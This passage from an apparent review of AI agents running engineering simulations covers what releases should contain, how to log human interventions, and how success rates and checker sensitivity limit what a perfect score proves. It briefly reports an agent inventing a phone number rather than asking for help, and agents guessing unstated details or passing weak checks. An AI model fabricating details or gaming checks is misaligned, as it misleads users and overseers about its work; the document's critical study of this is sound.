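The benchmark scores one result per agent on each task, so it doesn't measure how consistent each agent is. Ordinary code checked units, file formats and numerical tolerances, but a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the criteria that needed scientific interpretation.

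### What a release must contain

Repeating work from a paper alone is much harder than repeating it from the original files. Agents have largely solved CORE-Bench Hard, which supplies the authors' code. For an agent-run simulation, a complete release would contain:

| Purpose | Contents |
|---|---|
| Replay | Input files, the mesh itself, post-processing scripts, exact commands, and the versions of the solver and every library |
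| Re-run | The task as the agent received it, the model's version and settings, the harness, its instructions and tools, and any documents the agent could search |
| Checking the result | Raw output, the acceptance checks and their tolerances, and hashes of the files |
| Judging how typical the result is | Logs of every attempt, including the failures |

The release should include the mesh because meshing software can produce slightly different meshes from the same settings. It should also give the exact name of each boundary condition. Mesnard and Barba spent months looking for a "convective" outlet condition in OpenFOAM, until a typing mistake made the program list its options and they found it under "advective". They also recommend containers, which package the operating system and software together.

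*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing. Of these, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a more thorough release. In October 2026, its agent system worked on fourteen problems in fields including quantum information and astronomy, for about $180 in model usage. The published results are in seven deposits on Zenodo, a public archive. Each deposit contains the solution, the program that checks it, the task text, the agents' notebooks and search code, and hashes. The paper also gives commands for repeating the checks. Checking a circuit for quantum error correction takes a few seconds. Certifying another result, which the agent found for $0.60, takes about 45 minutes of processor time.

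An outsider can therefore confirm these results without running the agent. Repeating the search is harder, because the model's output varies and Ganesan reports only one sequence of sessions per problem, with no repeated seeds. The paper lists the outcomes of all 104 recorded attempts in the original campaigns, of which 39 scored better than the solution they started from.

A later project, the one closest to engineering design, used simulation to cut a chip component's energy use by 77.7%. When the paper appeared, the archive did not yet include the project's designs and evaluation code, or the files from three runs without human help.

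In one of those three runs, the agent wrote its own scoring rule backwards. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, but the rule would have scored a solution with 179 comparisons below the record of 180. The system tested the checking program on known cases, had another agent try to cheat it, and had a third agent check the final answer independently, but none of these steps revealed the mistake. A replay would have returned the same backward scores, so outsiders need the scoring rules as well as the scores. The mistake didn't affect the outcome in this run because the agent found no improvement.

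### Auditing expensive simulations

Anyone can repeat the water channel simulation in minutes, but few people can do the same for one that took weeks on a computing cluster. Mesnard and Barba doubt that anyone will reproduce large simulations that relied on a one-off allocation of computing time. They advise researchers to work up to such runs through smaller cases that others can fully reproduce.

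Researchers can also repeat the agent's decisions without repeating the computation. One full run of the lithium simulation took Park and colleagues about 12 GPU-hours. For larger tests, they checked the agent's files at each stage and, if the files passed, gave the agent results they had computed earlier. They ran each version of the system 300 times this way. The success rate rose from 29.7% for the basic version to 74.7% for the full one, and to 90.0% when the models reasoned for longer. However, borderline fits caused the errors in four of the eight full runs that had them, and the staged test could not produce such fits.

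If an agent has run many cases, an auditor can repeat a random sample. Take a sweep of 140 cases, the size of the fuel injector study, and suppose the auditor repeats 20:

- If 14 cases are wrong, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them.
- If only one case is wrong, the chance is 14%.
- If all 20 sampled cases are right, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 18 of the 140 are wrong.

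A sample with no errors suggests that most of the cases are right, but it can't show that all are. The auditor should choose the cases at random after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor its developers can give them special care. This inference also assumes that the auditor can recognise a wrong result. Rerunning the agent's files for the sampled cases would show only that they produce the reported numbers, so the auditor also needs to solve at least some of the cases independently.

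The most important cases deserve a check even if they are not in the sample. In a search for the best design, the most important case is the winning design, because an error that makes a design look better also makes it more likely to be selected.

When there is only one large simulation, an auditor has no other cases to sample but can still repeat parts of it, for example by restarting the solver from a saved state and comparing a short stretch with the original output. The auditor can also run a coarse simulation with a different solver, which takes relatively little compute. This won't confirm the third digit of a drag coefficient, but it would expose a pressure a thousand times too large.

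## Establishing that no person intervened

Outsiders who re-run an agent on their own computers can rule out help from its developers. Most readers have only the developers' account and perhaps a log. A log can show that nobody typed anything during a run, but not how many earlier runs the developers abandoned, how often they rewrote the prompt, or why they chose to report this run. If an agent succeeds in 30% of runs and its developers try eight times, they have a 94% chance of at least one success, and the log of that run could show no human help.

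### Where people help

Help that people give before they set the task is set-up rather than intervention.

| Type of help | Set-up | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A prompt written for this particular case | A hint, or a prompt rewritten after a failure |
| Files | A supplied mesh or input template | A corrected input file |
| Access | Passwords, licences and installed software | A restart, a new password or more time |
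| Decisions | The choice of task and acceptance limits | Approval of a plan, or the choice of which run to report |

Set-up by a person doesn't contradict a claim of "no human intervention", but it limits what the agent has shown it can do. For example, OpenFOAMGPT 2.0 worked from a supplied mesh, so it skipped mesh generation, a step that often caused trouble for the agents Xiao and colleagues tested.

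Developers can also make an intervention look like set-up by adding a hint to the prompt after a failed run and then starting a new run, whose log contains no intervention. A fair count would include the failed run as an attempt and the hint as an intervention, because a person saw the agent fail on this case and told it how to avoid the problem. Tuning the prompt on other cases is ordinary development and would not count as an intervention.

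*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) recommends recording when, why and how people intervene. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, after about eight person-hours of set-up and two dry runs. People intervened five times during the main run. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, which require a person for some steps, or to a crash in the agent software. The fifth was necessary because the agent couldn't find credentials it already had. The paper's summary mentions "only a single avoidable manual intervention", which is accurate but easy to misread as one intervention in total. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call.

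### Agents that guess instead of asking

A low number of interventions isn't always a good sign. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking, and Apple approved the app. The researchers think their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent the number.

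An agent can avoid needing intervention by guessing details that the user left out. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a request for a finite element model of a cube under compression, with no size, material or load. A language model with no clarification step immediately wrote a complete script for a 10 mm steel cube compressed by 0.5 mm, while the paper's own agent asked for the missing details. A model that guesses may simulate the wrong cube, so a claim of autonomy should come with a list of the assumptions the agent made.

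Lei and colleagues tested their system on six benchmark problems, and 16 of 18 runs passed. A second agent, rather than a person, played the engineer, who answers questions and approves the plan. The result therefore doesn't show that the system could work without an engineer.

### A bracket analysis with its errors left in

The mistakes in Wilke's analysis of a steel bracket, published in April 2026, are unusual evidence that nobody corrected the result. The agents had only a photograph, so they had to infer the bracket's shape and material, the load and the design code. Three of their seven finite element analyses used different assumptions about how the screws hold the bracket, and the other four changed the load, material or mesh. Wilke measured the real bracket afterwards and published the differences without changing the analysis.

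| Quantity | Agents' estimate | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm length | 125 mm | 150 mm | −17% |
| Thickness | 2.5 mm | 3.0 mm | −17% |
| Hole diameter | 5 mm | 6 mm | −17% |
| Nearest hole, distance from edge | 25 mm | 12.5 mm | +100% |
| Furthest hole, distance from edge | 100 mm | 119.5 mm | −16% |
| Mass | 118 g | 170 g | −31% |

The agents had given every dimension a plausible range of ±15%, and five of the ten dimensions fell outside it. The agents got the width, inner bend radius and countersink diameter exactly right.

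The two errors that matter most for strength partly cancel. In beam theory, for a load spread along the arm, the bending stress is proportional to L/t² and the deflection to L³/t³, where L is the arm length and t the thickness. The true values of L and t are both 1.2 times the estimates, so the calculated deflection stays at 7.5 mm, while the stress falls from 480 to 400 MPa. The allowable stress is 133 MPa, so the bracket still fails. But that conclusion depends on a load of 200 N, which the agents also inferred from the photograph and which can't be confirmed by measuring the bracket.

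An arm that is 25 mm too short is good evidence that nobody measured and corrected the geometry before the analyses ran. Disclosing the errors also lets readers see how large they were, which a success rate alone would not. An engineer must still sign off the report, so the claim of autonomy covers a first draft rather than a finished assessment.

The errors don't show whether this was the only attempt. Wilke states that it was the first full run on this photograph, made after tuning the prompt on unrelated shapes and freezing it. That is the right procedure, but readers of the April version have to take it on trust, because Wilke promises to release the prompt and files only once a journal accepts the paper.

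Even if everything happened as described, one example can't establish a success rate. At 22 minutes and about a dollar per run, analysing 20 more photographs would cost about $20 and take about seven hours, plus the time to measure the brackets.

### Disclosure in AI research and mathematics

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. They list three interventions: fixing a bug in the agent software, extending the deadline by 24 hours, and asking for a clearer rewrite. They mention separately that people provided credentials and set up the code repository.

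They also disclose two pilot runs on the same questions, which led them to change the agents' instructions, and a later run with a different model, making five runs in total. The software automatically reset the agent's session 14 times in one main run and five in the other.

The original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Hidden human help would matter less here than in a claimed success, because failing despite help would strengthen the conclusion that the agents weren't good enough. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers who send AI-written papers to blind review can report only the acceptances.

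*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference-accepted paper that researchers at Sakana AI produced with an agent system. People chose the topic, the benchmarks and the rules for a valid method. They also moved the best method to a new type of task, checked the results and references, and toned down exaggerated claims. The researchers state that they submitted only one paper, which rules out choosing among several submissions but not among earlier drafts or experiments.

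Lange and colleagues also found that, before submission, people added words equal to 17.5% of the system's draft and deleted 10.7%. These counts are a poor measure of how much an edit matters. One edit of only a few words changed a finding, from the claim that a method "significantly exceeds" its rival to the claim that it "performs on par with" it. The researchers present the paper as their own work, done with the system as a tool, and their account of the process supports this.

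First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics, shows how outsiders can remove some of the doubt. Its rules barred human mathematical input, Scientific American reported. OpenAI disclosed in *First Proof submissions* that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, had asked the model to expand proofs after expert feedback, and, for some problems, had picked the best of a few attempts. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, questioned how anyone could separate the human and AI contributions once people were involved. For the second batch of problems, the organisers ran every query themselves, according to Harvard FAS. The organisers of a simulation benchmark could do the same.

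### A record of interventions

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the more detailed records of human involvement in a long simulation project. Its agent system spent several weeks studying how gases change the surface of copper–zinc catalysts, using 13,679 tool calls and about 970 GPU-hours. People were not allowed to edit files directly. They could only send the system a message or approve or reject a proposal, and the system logged these messages and decisions.

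The paper lists 16 human inputs: the original task and 15 interventions, which were three technical corrections, one restriction on the method, two changes of goal and nine decisions at key points. Some of these decisions greatly influenced the study. People chose which research proposal to pursue, accepted calculations that had not fully converged, and approved the final claims.

It can also be hard to tell whether the system or a person fixed a problem. One calculation became stuck in a restart loop. The paper describes the system as tracing and fixing the fault, but its table of interventions lists the same fix as a human correction.

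Fei and colleagues separate four technical interventions, which they turned into reusable instructions, from the oversight that every new project would need. This distinction is reasonable for estimating how much help the next project will need, but the four interventions still count as human help in this project.

A useful record needs five entries for each intervention: the time, the person, the action, the reason and the effect. For the water channel simulation, it might look like this:

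| Time | Person | Action | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | Engineer A | Restarted the server | Power failure | Run 06 resumed with the same files |
| 11:15 | Engineer A | Told the agent to divide the pressure by density | Reynolds number was 6,700 | Inlet pressure changed from 0.008 to 0.000008, and run 07 replaced run 06 |
| 11:58 | Engineer B | Approved run 07 for the report | All checks passed | Reported speed is 0.001 m/s |

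The restart gave the agent no engineering help, while the second intervention supplied the right answer to the hardest part of the problem. Recording the reason for each intervention and its effect lets readers make that distinction themselves. In the graphene study, where a person found the faults in the reaction model, such a record would also let readers separate the results obtained before each correction from those obtained after it.

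The harness can fill in the time and the action, and it can hash the case files before and after. If a file's hash changes but neither the agent nor a logged intervention accounts for it, someone may have edited the file without logging it.

### Registering runs before they start

A record of interventions covers only the runs that developers choose to disclose. Developers could reveal the others by registering each run before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. They would send an outside registry the task, the model version, the supplied files, the acceptance checks, the planned number of runs, and hashes of the prompt and harness. They would later have to report an outcome for every registered run, including any they stopped early.

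Registration doesn't prevent developers from practicing on the same task in unregistered runs. To address this, someone else could choose the task after the developers register the hashes of their prompt and harness. The developers could also use a separate account with the model provider and publish its usage totals. If the account used five times as many tokens as the registered runs, the developers would have to explain the difference.

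### Counting the same 20 runs in three ways

Suppose developers start 20 runs, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Runs | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the acceptance checks without help | 11 | 0 |
| Passed after at least one intervention | 5 | 8 |
| Abandoned | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | **20** | **14** |

The six interventions in the abandoned runs include the four decisions to stop. The success rate depends on which runs the developers count and whether they allow help:

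| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out abandoned runs and allow help | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Count every run and allow help | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Count every run and allow no help | 11 of 20 | 55% |

All three calculations are correct, but only the 55% measures how often the agent succeeded without human help.

Published figures can differ for similar reasons. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 97.8% and a first-try success rate of 85.4% from the same database of finite element simulations. The database contains 1,369 runs but only 421 separate agent tasks, so the two percentages may have different denominators. The figures also exclude a controlled set of tests and all runs with other solvers.

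Developers should also report the number of interventions per attempted run, which in the example is 14/20, or 0.7. Leaving out the abandoned runs would lower it to 8/16, or 0.5, because people often try to rescue a run before giving up on it. Developers should also give the share of runs with any intervention, here 9 of 20, or 45%, because an average doesn't show whether the help was spread evenly or concentrated in a few difficult cases.

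## What a 100% success rate does and does not show

Even if developers count every run and disclose every intervention, the success rate they report may be weak evidence that the results are right. The problem is greatest when the rate is 100%, which may be due to an excellent agent, a narrow set of tasks, or a check that almost nothing fails.

### The 455 runs of OpenFOAMGPT 2.0

In April 2025, Feng, Xu and Chu (2025), in *OpenFOAMGPT 2.0*, reported 100% success and 100% reproducibility over 455 fluid simulations. Their system ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and divided the work among four agents. One planned the study, one wrote a separate prompt for each simulation, one wrote and ran the OpenFOAM files, and one processed the results. Their test table comes to this:

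| Case | Simulations in a series | Repeats | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fluid between plates | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Two fluids between plates | 4 | 10 | 40 | 100% |
| One fluid through a porous material | 8 | 10 | 80 | 100% |
| Two fluids through a porous material | 5 | 5 | 25 | 100% |
| Air around a motorbike | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100% |
| One fluid through a porous material, long series | 100 | 2 | 200 | 100% |
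| **Total** | | **47** | **455** | **100%** |

The table covers five types of case, because two of its rows describe the same porous flow. That flow accounts for 280 of the runs. In one of the two long series, all 100 simulations had identical settings. If every repeat also used the same settings as its original, the table includes at most 129 different simulations.

The paper does include real acceptance checks. For a single fluid between plates, the agent compared its simulated speeds with the exact formula, the same one that gives the water channel's 0.001 m/s, without being told to. They agreed closely. The system also ran the two-fluid flow on five meshes, from 5 × 10 to 40 × 80 cells, and the porous flow on another five. In the porous material, the flow rate rose in proportion to the pressure at first and then less than proportionally, as theory predicts. These checks make it likely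 that the simulations in the paper's figures were sensible.

The mesh study is less conclusive than it looks because the refinement was small. The permeability, a measure of how easily fluid passes through the material, changed by less than 2% between meshes 600 and 700 cells long, and the system chose the coarser one. If the change were a full 2% and the scheme second-order, the permeability computed on the chosen mesh would differ by about 7.5% from the value for infinitely small cells.

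More importantly, the paper doesn't state what counted as a success in the table. Only the flows between plates, which make up 50 of the 455 runs, have exact solutions, and the paper doesn't mention comparing every repeat with them. The system feeds error logs back to the model until the simulation succeeds, but the paper doesn't give a limit on the number of rounds or report how many the runs needed. If the table uses the same definition of success as this loop, a run could fail only by never finishing.

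Three other conditions helped the runs succeed. Feng and colleagues report their result for "well-formulated user queries", supplied the motorbike mesh, and set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output more uniform. These are reasonable choices, and nothing in the paper shows that any of the 455 runs failed. But the success rate was measured on clear requests for familiar flows, repeated many times.

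A success count can miss small errors, and one mesh size in the paper may be an example. The system simulated eight pieces of the porous material, from 0.5 to 4 mm long, and the paper states that it kept the mesh resolution constant. Seven of the pieces have 150 cells per millimetre, but the 2.5 mm piece has 400 cells, or 160 per millimetre, instead of 375. This may be a misprint, or the agent may have made a mistake, perhaps because the earlier mesh study includes a mesh of 400 × 200 cells. Only the logs could show which. A slightly finer mesh would do no harm, but a mistake by the agent would contradict the paper's statement that the system got every parameter right.

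OpenFOAMGPT was hard for outsiders to check because its source code was unavailable, so Yue and colleagues left it out of one comparison. For another, they imitated the first version by removing the repair step from their own system. The imitation ran 37.3% of 110 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45.5% with GPT-4o. Since the real system had a repair loop, these figures are poor evidence about the first version and even weaker evidence about the second.

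### How much a perfect record can prove

Suppose, for now, that the table's check catches every error. Let each run fail with probability f, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n. The answer depends on what counts as one trial, and that depends on the claim:

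| Claim | Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Another simulation like these would succeed | 455 simulations | 0.7% |
| Another repeat of a whole series would succeed | 47 repeats | 6% |
| A new type of flow would succeed | 5 types | 45% |

The 0.7% figure is valid only if the 455 runs were independent, and they were not. When two prompts differ only in one pressure value, a model at temperature 0 will write nearly the same files for both. If the files for 1 Pa are right, those for 1.1 Pa almost certainly are too. If the model misunderstood the task, it would likely repeat the error throughout the series.

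Counting whole series allows for this, although ten repeats of one request at temperature 0 may still be nearly identical. For a user with a new kind of problem, the relevant figure is the 45%. Even that figure assumes the five types are a random sample of users' problems, but Feng and colleagues chose them to cover a range of difficulty.

Statisticians have a formula for cases between these extremes. If n runs fall into equal groups of m, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the runs are worth about

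n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five groups of 91 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 455 runs are worth about 46, and the bound rises from 0.7% to 6%. The actual groups are very unequal, which reduces the number further.

This correction noticeably widens the interval in the computer-aided design study by Rodrigues and colleagues, where 22 of 156 single attempts (14.1%) were silent failures. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of 9.5% to 20.4%. But the attempts covered only 13 parts, and grouping them by part gives an interval of 5.8% to 24.4%. Qu and colleagues avoid the problem by counting their 30 urban wind tasks as the observations, rather than the 56 simulations within them.

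### Twelve out of twelve

Park, Moon and Ryu developed MCP-SIM, which turns a short request into code for FEniCS, a finite element package. *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation* reports their tests on 12 tasks, from a stretched plate with a hole to a spreading crack. GPT-4 solved six in one attempt each. Adding an agent that fills in missing details raised this to eight, adding one that diagnoses errors raised it to ten, and the full system with shared memory solved all 12.

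By the formula above, a system with a failure rate of up to 22% could plausibly do as well. The last improvement, from 10 to 12, is too small to show that the shared memory helped.

The paper's evidence of success is that residuals fell below 10⁻⁶ and the results looked physically plausible. The request for the hardest task was one sentence about a crack in a square with a circle at its centre. The system needed ten rounds of repair, after which the researchers judged that the crack's path matched a published study.

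A supplement by Park and Ryu prints the code for the three hardest tasks. In one of them, the system had to simulate a piezoelectric material, which changes shape when a voltage is applied across it. The printed code solves

∫ (C·ε(u)) : ε(v) dV − ∫ D·∇ψ dV = 0,

where u is the displacement, ε the strain, C the stiffness, D the electric displacement, and v and ψ are test functions. The first integral is the balance of forces, and it should include the stress that the voltage causes. It has no electrical term at all. The material in this simulation therefore moves by the same amount at any voltage.

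Park and Ryu describe the coupling terms as correct. The residual could not have revealed the fault, because the code solves linear equations directly and the residual would be tiny even if the equations were wrong. The picture could still look plausible, because the code also moves one end of the material by a set amount. A second run at zero volts would have exposed the fault, because the displacement would not have changed. If the printed code produced the result the researchers counted, the true score is at most 11 out of 12.

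### When the check misses most errors

The zero-failure bound assumes that someone would notice a failure. To drop that assumption, let p be the share of runs that are truly right, and let s be the checker sensitivity, the share of wrong results that the check catches. Every right result passes. A wrong result passes with probability 1 − s. The success rate that the developers see is therefore

observed success = p + (1 − p)(1 − s).

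If the check catches every failure, s = 1 and the observed success rate equals p. If it catches none, s = 0 and the observed success rate is 100% for any agent.

Compare two systems, each tested on 20 independent tasks:

| | Sound agent, perfect check | Poor agent, weak check |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, p | 99% | 60% |
| Checker sensitivity, s | 100% | 2% |
| Expected observed success | 99% | 99.2% |
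| Chance of scoring 20 out of 20 | 82% | 85% |

The poor agent is slightly more likely to get a perfect score, so someone who thought the two equally likely before the test would still put the odds at about even after seeing one.

Measured sensitivities for weak checks are not far above 2%. In the urban wind study, the basic agent earned no numerical points on 24 tasks, and the score for files and records fell short of its maximum on only two of them, a sensitivity of 8%. With so few tasks, the true value could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%.

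In the FoamBench results from Yin and colleagues, EasyFoam failed to produce an acceptable result on 74 of the 126 tasks, and the execution check would have caught three of those failures (4%). It would have caught 51 of 121 failures (42%) for Foam-Agent and 82 of 105 (78%) for ChatCFD. The check is far less sensitive for EasyFoam, which is the best of the three at finishing runs. An agent that fixes every error that produces a message leaves only the errors that don't, so a repair loop lowers the sensitivity of whatever check it uses as its stopping rule. If the agent must pass a check before it may stop, that check catches none of the failures among the runs that finish.

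The sensitivity also changes what a perfect record can prove. If n independent runs all pass, the true failure rate can be as high as the zero-failure bound divided by s:

| Runs without a failure | s = 100% | s = 50% | s = 10% | s = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 455 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 7% | 33% |
| 47 | 6% | 12% | 62% | No limit |
| 12 | 22% | 44% | No limit | No limit |

Improving the check usually takes fewer resources than adding runs, though both lower the bound. Raising s from 2% to 100% lowers the bound as much as running 50 times as many simulations.

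### Measuring the check with seeded faults

Developers can measure s directly by inserting known errors, called seeded faults, into cases that are known to be right:

1. Take a set of correct cases, preferably ones with exact or well-tested answers.
2. Have someone who did not write the check insert one fault into a copy of each.
3. Run the solver on the faulty copies, without letting the agent repair them.
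4. Apply the check exactly as in the real test, and count how many faults it catches.
5. Apply it to harmless variants too, and count how many it wrongly rejects.

The water channel shows why the choice of faults matters:

| Seeded fault | Effect on the peak speed |
|---|---|
| Inlet pressure entered in pascals | 1,000 times too high |
| Channel 11 mm high instead of 10 mm | 21% too high |
| Run stopped after 20 seconds | 14% too low |
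| Viscosity 5% too high | 5% too low |
| Two cells across the gap | None, but the flow rate is 50% too high |

A check that allows a 10% error in the peak speed catches the top three, so its sensitivity on this set is 60%. An execution check catches none. If the set contained only pressures a thousand times too large, the speed check would score 100% and look better than it is. The seeded faults should therefore resemble the mistakes that agents make, including small ones, and developers should report the results by type of fault.

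Twenty seeded faults are enough to tell the two systems above apart. A check with a sensitivity of 2% has a 94% chance of catching at most one of them. If a check catches all 20, its sensitivity to faults of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. With such a check, a perfect score on the agent's tasks is evidence that the agent is sound. The agent that is right 60% of the time would score 20 out of 20 in about one test in 5,000, while the sound agent would do so at least 82% of the time.

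Some of the checks discussed earlier have been tested this way. The MooseBench verifier flagged 98% of more than 1,300 harmful changes. The ExtFoamBench checks rejected all ten altered reference cases. This supports a sensitivity of at least 74%, but only to changes as drastic as reversed gravity.

Step 5 matters because a check that rejects everything has perfect sensitivity. If a check wrongly rejects a fraction *a* of correct results, the observed rate becomes p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − s). With a = 5%, even a flawless agent would have a 36% chance of scoring 20 out of 20.

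### Other ways to reach 100%

A 100% success rate over many runs can reflect success on just one easy task. *FeaGPT* (Qi, Xu and Chu, 2025) reports that its stress-analysis system completed its analysis of all 432 versions of an aircraft wing, which differed in three thicknesses and in the number of internal supports. For every version, the system recognised a wing pattern already in its library and filled in the dimensions with a fixed script. This is good engineering, because writing a new script for each wing could introduce unwanted differences. However, the language model interpreted only one request, so the 432 successes are strong evidence that the script is robust but almost no evidence of how the model would handle a different request.

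Retries also raise the success rate. Yue and colleagues found that Foam-Agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran 45% to 57% of its 110 tasks without its repair step and 86% to 88% with up to ten rounds of repair. Both measurements are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a paper reports.

*Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports another 432 wing analyses with a 100% success rate and "zero mesh generation failures". It also calls mesh quality problems "the most frequent failure type" and allows three recovery attempts. The two statements are compatible if the count includes only final outcomes, or if the mesh problems arose in other runs, but the paper doesn't specify which.

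Before the 432 stress analyses, the same system simulated the air flow and noise of 12 combinations of wing section, speed and angle. A few hand calculations raise doubts about those results:

- The table of cases lists a chord (the width of the wing from front to back) of 0.10 m and a Reynolds number of 291,000 at 25 m/s. In ordinary air, those values would give about 167,000. All 12 rows are off by the same factor, as if the chord were 0.175 m.
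- At each speed, the four wing sections had identical noise levels to a tenth of a decibel, at every angle tested. The paper presents this as a finding about the physics. It is also what one would see if the data for each wing never reached the noise model.
- The noise rose by 3.1 decibels between 25 and 35 m/s, which the paper describes as consistent with sound power growing as the fifth or sixth power of speed. That would be a rise of 7.3 to 8.8 decibels. The reported rise fits roughly the second power.

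Some of these may be errors in the write-up rather than the simulations. None would stop a program from running. The noise results also affected the design, because the system stopped using noise to choose between wing sections.

Developers can also reach 100% by leaving out failures. *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems* (2026) instead reports that its automated pipeline produced usable data for 189 of 200 attempted designs, a success rate of 94.5%. The researchers listed the geometry operations that had failed and found that a finer mesh helped in diagnostic reruns, but they did not add the repaired designs to the data. If they had counted only the designs they kept, they could have reported 189 out of 189. The lower figure is more useful because it shows other engineers that some combinations of dimensions don't produce a valid part.

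Excluding a run can be fair when the failure came from outside the system being tested. Qu and colleagues treat runs lost to platform or model-service failures as missing rather than zero. For one version of their system, this left scores for 28 of the 30 tasks. They report that number and compare the versions on the scored tasks they have in common, so readers can see what the exclusion changed.

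### How a success rate loses its conditions

Six months after OpenFOAMGPT 2.0 appeared, the introduction to the FeaGPT paper credited it with "achieving 100% success rate in fully automated end-to-end CFD execution". That sentence omits that the queries were well formulated, that the tests covered five types of case, and that a mesh was supplied. The last omission matters most, because "end-to-end" suggests that the system made every mesh itself. Ran Xu and Xu Chu co-wrote both papers, so the later one is not independent confirmation.

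Other success rates change in the same way when later papers cite them. The Engineering.ai paper gives Foam-Agent an "88.2% success rate on 110 simulation tasks", although that figure is the share of cases that ran. Qu and colleagues describe the same number more clearly as "execution success". Readers who see a success rate in an introduction should check the original test for the number of separate tasks and the pass criterion.

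The FeaGPT paper also reports a "100% success rate" for a single mounting plate with a hole in it. The system compared the plate's volume with the correct value, 114,345 mm³, which anyone can confirm with a calculator. This is a strong check, unlike the hundreds of runs with no stated criterion, but one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

### When a perfect score is credible

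A 100% success rate is more credible when other systems fail the same test. In the design study by Rodrigues and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 39 attempts, three for each of 13 parts, when it had to see exact measurements before claiming success. Under the same rule, the other three models scored 54%, 62% and 95%, which shows that the tasks were hard enough for some models to fail and that the check could detect those failures.

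The researchers also tested the check, requiring it to accept a correct reference solution for every part before they scored any agent. The check later went through the audit and the engineer's blind review described above. Failures counted against the agents. The researchers published the final code and measurements for every graded attempt, so outsiders can repeat the grading.

A perfect score on 39 independent attempts would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%. Counting the 13 parts as the trials raises that limit to 21%. The parts are also simple ones, such as washers and flanges. Luck may have contributed a little, since this was the only perfect score among the 12 combinations of four models and three main conditions. The score also reflects the measuring rule as well as the model. When the researchers let the same model claim success without seeing the final measurements,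 four of its 39 attempts were silent failures.
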